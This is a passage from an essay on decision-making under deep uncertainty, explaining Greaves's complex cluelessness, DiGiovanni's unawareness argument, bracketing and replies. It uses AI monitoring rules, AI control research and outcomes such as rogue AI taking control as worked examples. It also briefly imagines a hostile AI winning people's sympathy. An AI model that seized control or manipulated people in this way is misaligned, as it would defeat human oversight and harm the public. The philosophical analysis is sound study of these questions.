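Other unknown effects have no exact counterpart. Charity evaluators recommend the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, because the nets prevent the deaths of young children at low cost. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through its effect on how many children people have, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign-funded health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. Greaves uses the term *complex cluelessness* for cases like this, where a person has some reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one action would tend to be much better than those of another, other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

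Treating the two sides as equally likely would be arbitrary here, because the arguments are of different kinds and nothing suggests that they balance. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited (2019)*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.)

Many questions about AI safety have this structure. Better monitoring could catch dangerous models or make developers complacent. These effects are not symmetric, because they depend on different facts about software, people and companies.

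### A rule for sets of probabilities

One way to represent such a state of mind is with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. The set contains every assignment that the evidence doesn't rule out. One action is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value under *every* assignment in the set. If each action has the higher expected value under some of the assignments, neither is better, and they aren't equally good either.

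Suppose a monitoring rule for AI developers could cut the chance of a catastrophe by as much as 3 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1. If the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, the rule's expected benefit ranges from +3 to −1. The rule is better than doing nothing under some probabilities in the set and worse under others, so it ranks neither above nor below doing nothing.

Going ahead based on the middle of the range, a cut of 1 point, would treat all the values as equally likely. The planner used a set of values because nothing in the evidence justified equal weights or any others.

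Being unranked is different from being equally good. If the monitoring rule and doing nothing were equally good, any small extra benefit from the rule would make it the better choice. But if the rule also brought a guaranteed benefit of 0.5 units, its range would become +3.5 to −0.5, and the two options would still be unranked. The guaranteed benefit would have to exceed 1 unit for the rule to be better than doing nothing under every probability.

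Philosophers disagree about what people may do when their options are unranked. Greaves considers three answers. Applied to the monitoring rule, they would mean that the planner may choose either option, that both are wrong, or that there is no fact about which is permissible. She tentatively finds the third the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. She also takes seriously the possibility that a rational person should simply settle on some probabilities and act on them.

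Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that the rule is in tension with many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed, because the indirect effects of actions are overwhelmingly important and very hard to know.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He argues that giving moral weight to everyone whom one's actions might affect, however distant in time or space, does not by itself provide a reason to prefer one strategy to another.

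Outcomes that nobody has imagined can be grouped into a single *catch-all* category, but DiGiovanni thinks an estimate of its value would be arbitrary. For example, someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might realise that the campaign could help a hostile AI win people's sympathy. This should change their view of what else they have missed. The size of the change depends on how likely they were to make this discovery given each possibility for what the catch-all contains, and they have no basis for estimating that. The ideas that people have thought of are also a biased sample, shaped by their interests, friends and reading. They can't correct for the bias because they don't know its overall direction.

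Familiar categories are also a problem, because each covers many different worlds. "Humans stay in control" could mean a kind and thoughtful civilisation or a cruel dictatorship. Planners can divide a category by adding features, but ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 categories, and each still needs its own catch-all.

DiGiovanni illustrates both problems with research on AI control. He multiplies the change in the probability of each long-term outcome by its value and adds up the results, using estimates he describes as wild guesses. Here is one of his pairs of cases, which differ only in the value he assigns to a future under benevolent humans.

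| Long-term outcome | Change in its chance | Value in case 1 | Value in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in control | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +1.0 points | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

In both cases, the research makes a takeover by rogue AI less likely, as its supporters want, but in case 2 it is still harmful overall. With the other numbers fixed, it does good only if a future under benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as one under rogue AI, because only half of the prevented takeovers lead to benevolent human control.

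Case 2 also depends on an unusual point of view, in which a future under benevolent humans is worth less than one in which AI has taken permanent control. Someone who adds up all welfare across the universe might conceivably hold that view, but it would be an odd assumption for a government that aims to protect its citizens. DiGiovanni's other examples don't need this assumption. In one, the verdict reverses because the research raises the chance of a takeover by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by the same amount, while also changing the chance of other outcomes.

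### How wide the set should be

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that such wide ranges are unreasonable. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. The strongest form of their reply is that a possibility doesn't belong in the set merely because someone can describe it. If no reasonable person could think that the monitoring rule would raise the chance of catastrophe, the planner should remove that end of the range, and the rest of the range favours going ahead.

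DiGiovanni answers that they significantly understate how such work could backfire. One reader of his essay objected that the backfire story about digital minds was very implausible, and that failing to find a better one after a serious search is evidence that none exists. The strength of that evidence depends on who searched. People who have spent years promoting a measure are badly placed to find its faults, so a planner should give more weight to a search by people who would like to see it fail.

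The reply seems stronger for some measures than for others. Food reserves seem unlikely to raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by a full percentage point. A new way to contain untrusted models could much more plausibly do so, because developers might use it to justify running models they would otherwise have shelved.

A related reply is that the unknown good and bad effects cancel, as they do for the old lady at the road. DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also called *Cluelessness*, answers that this assumption fails once someone discovers a new consideration, because the discovery is evidence about those still unknown. A commenter called this great news because people could use the evidence to improve their estimates and then act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and it is unclear what the overall update should be, which is different from having no reason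 to update.

Others defend precise guesses by pointing out that forecasters do better than chance on difficult political questions. They argue that people's guesses about the long-term effects of their actions may also be slightly better than chance, which would be enough to guide a choice. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasting records are weak evidence for this, but says nobody knows how to weigh them against the biases in which ideas occur to people. Forecasters also find out whether they were right about political questions, but nobody can yet check a forecast about civilisation after superintelligence.

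### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Another reply is to ignore the effects that nobody can assess and decide by the others. People make most decisions roughly this way, and a theory called *bracketing* tries to make the approach precise. But the answer can depend on how one groups the effects.

Suppose a measure would certainly benefit people alive today by 2 units, and the planner's set contains two probabilities for its effects on two later groups, B and C. Under one, B loses 6 units and C gains 2. Under the other, B gains 2 and C loses 6. Nobody can say whether the measure is good or bad for B, and the same is true for C. If the planner sets both groups aside, only the benefit to people today is left, and the measure looks good. But B and C together lose 4 units under either probability, so the measure does 2 units of harm overall.

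In *bottom-up* bracketing, we consider how each individual would fare and ignore those for whom there is no answer, which favours the measure. In *top-down* bracketing, we consider the largest group for which there is an answer, which leads us to reject the measure. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, describe an essay that defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people and not from totals. The essay came joint second in the Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. DiGiovanni, one of the three judges, said the essay moved him towards bottom-up bracketing. He still doubts that the best versions will give much guidance, because even donating bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Mogensen, another judge, pointed out that the result may depend on how one identifies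 people who don't exist yet.

Ignoring an effect is most defensible when nobody has specific information about it. With AI safety measures, people often do have such information. A planner who has heard a good argument that a measure will make developers complacent can't ignore that effect just because nobody knows how large it will be.

### Relying on capacities that have helped before

Some measures have long helped people deal with problems nobody foresaw. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800, who could not have predicted nuclear weapons or computers but might have guessed that peace, wisdom, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions would be valuable. Promoting them might have been close to the best thing the altruist could have done, and the same may be true today. Greaves and MacAskill also suggest building up the resources of later people who share one's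 values, since those people will know more.

DiGiovanni accepts the historical case on the scale of two centuries. Events over that period were surprising, but human biology and ordinary social and economic forces determined most of what happened to people. He doubts that the record is much evidence about the spread of superintelligent AI through space, where quite different processes may dominate. Even saving money could do harm on that scale, for instance if other people copied the saver and missed an urgent opportunity.

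This last worry seems too weak to affect most decisions, because it would apply equally to almost anything. But the general point counts against claiming that broad capacities are good in every possible future. It is a much weaker objection to relying on them when planning for the next few decades, where the historical record is most relevant.

### Challenges to the rule

Several critics accept sets of probabilities but reject the rule that DiGiovanni applies to them. The rule is very sensitive to outliers. Under DiGiovanni's rule, the planner should adopt the monitoring rule if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 points even on the least favourable probability in the set. If that one figure changes to a rise of 0.01 points, the recommendation disappears, although the planner's beliefs have barely changed.

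Magnus Vinding, whose essay shared second place, proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The monitoring rule's benefit of −1 to +3 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 2, so it scores 0.5 against doing nothing, which has a fixed value of 0. If the range were −0.01 to +3, the rule would score 0.99. This removes the sudden jump, but the score depends entirely on the two ends of the range. Jesse Clifton, the third judge, objected that the boundaries of such sets are too fuzzy in practice for planners to say even how strongly they prefer an option.

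The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, uses the rule's own logic to exclude some options. Suppose the planner's set contains only two probabilities. Measure P is worth 3 under one and −1 under the other, measure Q is worth −1 and 3, and measure R is worth 0.5 under both. None of them beats another under both probabilities, so the rule allows any of them. But tossing a coin to choose between P and Q has an expected value of 1 under both, which is better than R or doing nothing. Thornley argues that people can sometimes identify and eliminate options like R, which are not best under any probability.

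Clifton called this a neat argument but was not persuaded that it solves the problem. An option that is best under one probability could be terrible under another, and it may be hard to tell in practice which options are not best under any probability. Few governments would choose between two safety policies by tossing a coin, though they could sometimes fund both.

The competition attracted 76 essays, and Aldred and Tremlett report that none significantly changed the judges' minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since its author was one of the three judges and the other two had already written about the problem. It does suggest that the argument has no obvious mistake.

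### Choosing anyway

A natural response is to carry on as before, because people still have their old reasons if the argument is wrong, and no other action is better if it is right. One reader repeatedly argued this in the comments on DiGiovanni's post. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) defends a more careful version that favours simple, robust arguments.

DiGiovanni replies that the argument leaves other values intact, including honesty and compassion, so it does matter whether the argument is right. Suppose officials could get a safety law passed only by lying to the public about the danger. If their case for the law rests on its effects across the whole future, and they can't assess those effects, only the reason against lying remains. Carrying on as before is much easier to defend when no other value opposes the action.

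Narrower goals can also help, because DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values. He thinks people can trust their judgement at a given scale if they understand what determines the results and have a record of success in similar cases. A company that wants to stop thieves from copying its model probably meets both conditions. A government that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe within 20 years meets them for computer security and emergency supplies, but not for the behaviour of superintelligent systems.

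A narrower goal doesn't guarantee an answer. Greaves notes that people who care only about their own families face choices with the same structure, such as which job to take or whether to have children. Suppose that, over 20 years, the monitoring rule changes the chance of catastrophe by anything from a cut of 2 percentage points to a rise of 0.5, because developers may become complacent well within that time. The government still can't tell whether having the rule is better than not having it. It would do better to change the rule, perhaps by requiring developers to keep their existing release standards. If that left a range from a cut of 2 points to a cut of 0.2, every probability in the set would favour going ahead.

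Planners can sometimes choose between two measures without knowing whether either is better than doing nothing. If a second version of the monitoring rule does everything the first does, has the same side effects and costs less, it is the better version whatever probabilities planners assign to the outcomes, even if both might backfire. Testing a plan against a list of futures is also still useful for finding faults, even if the list leaves out many others.

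Some choices will stay arbitrary after all this. Greaves notes that most people learn to live with some arbitrariness in everyday decisions, and that someone who froze whenever the arguments were inconclusive would seem unwell. DiGiovanni asks for honesty about the arbitrariness. A planner who records that they chose a strategy because nobody had offered a better one is more likely to notice when a better one appears.
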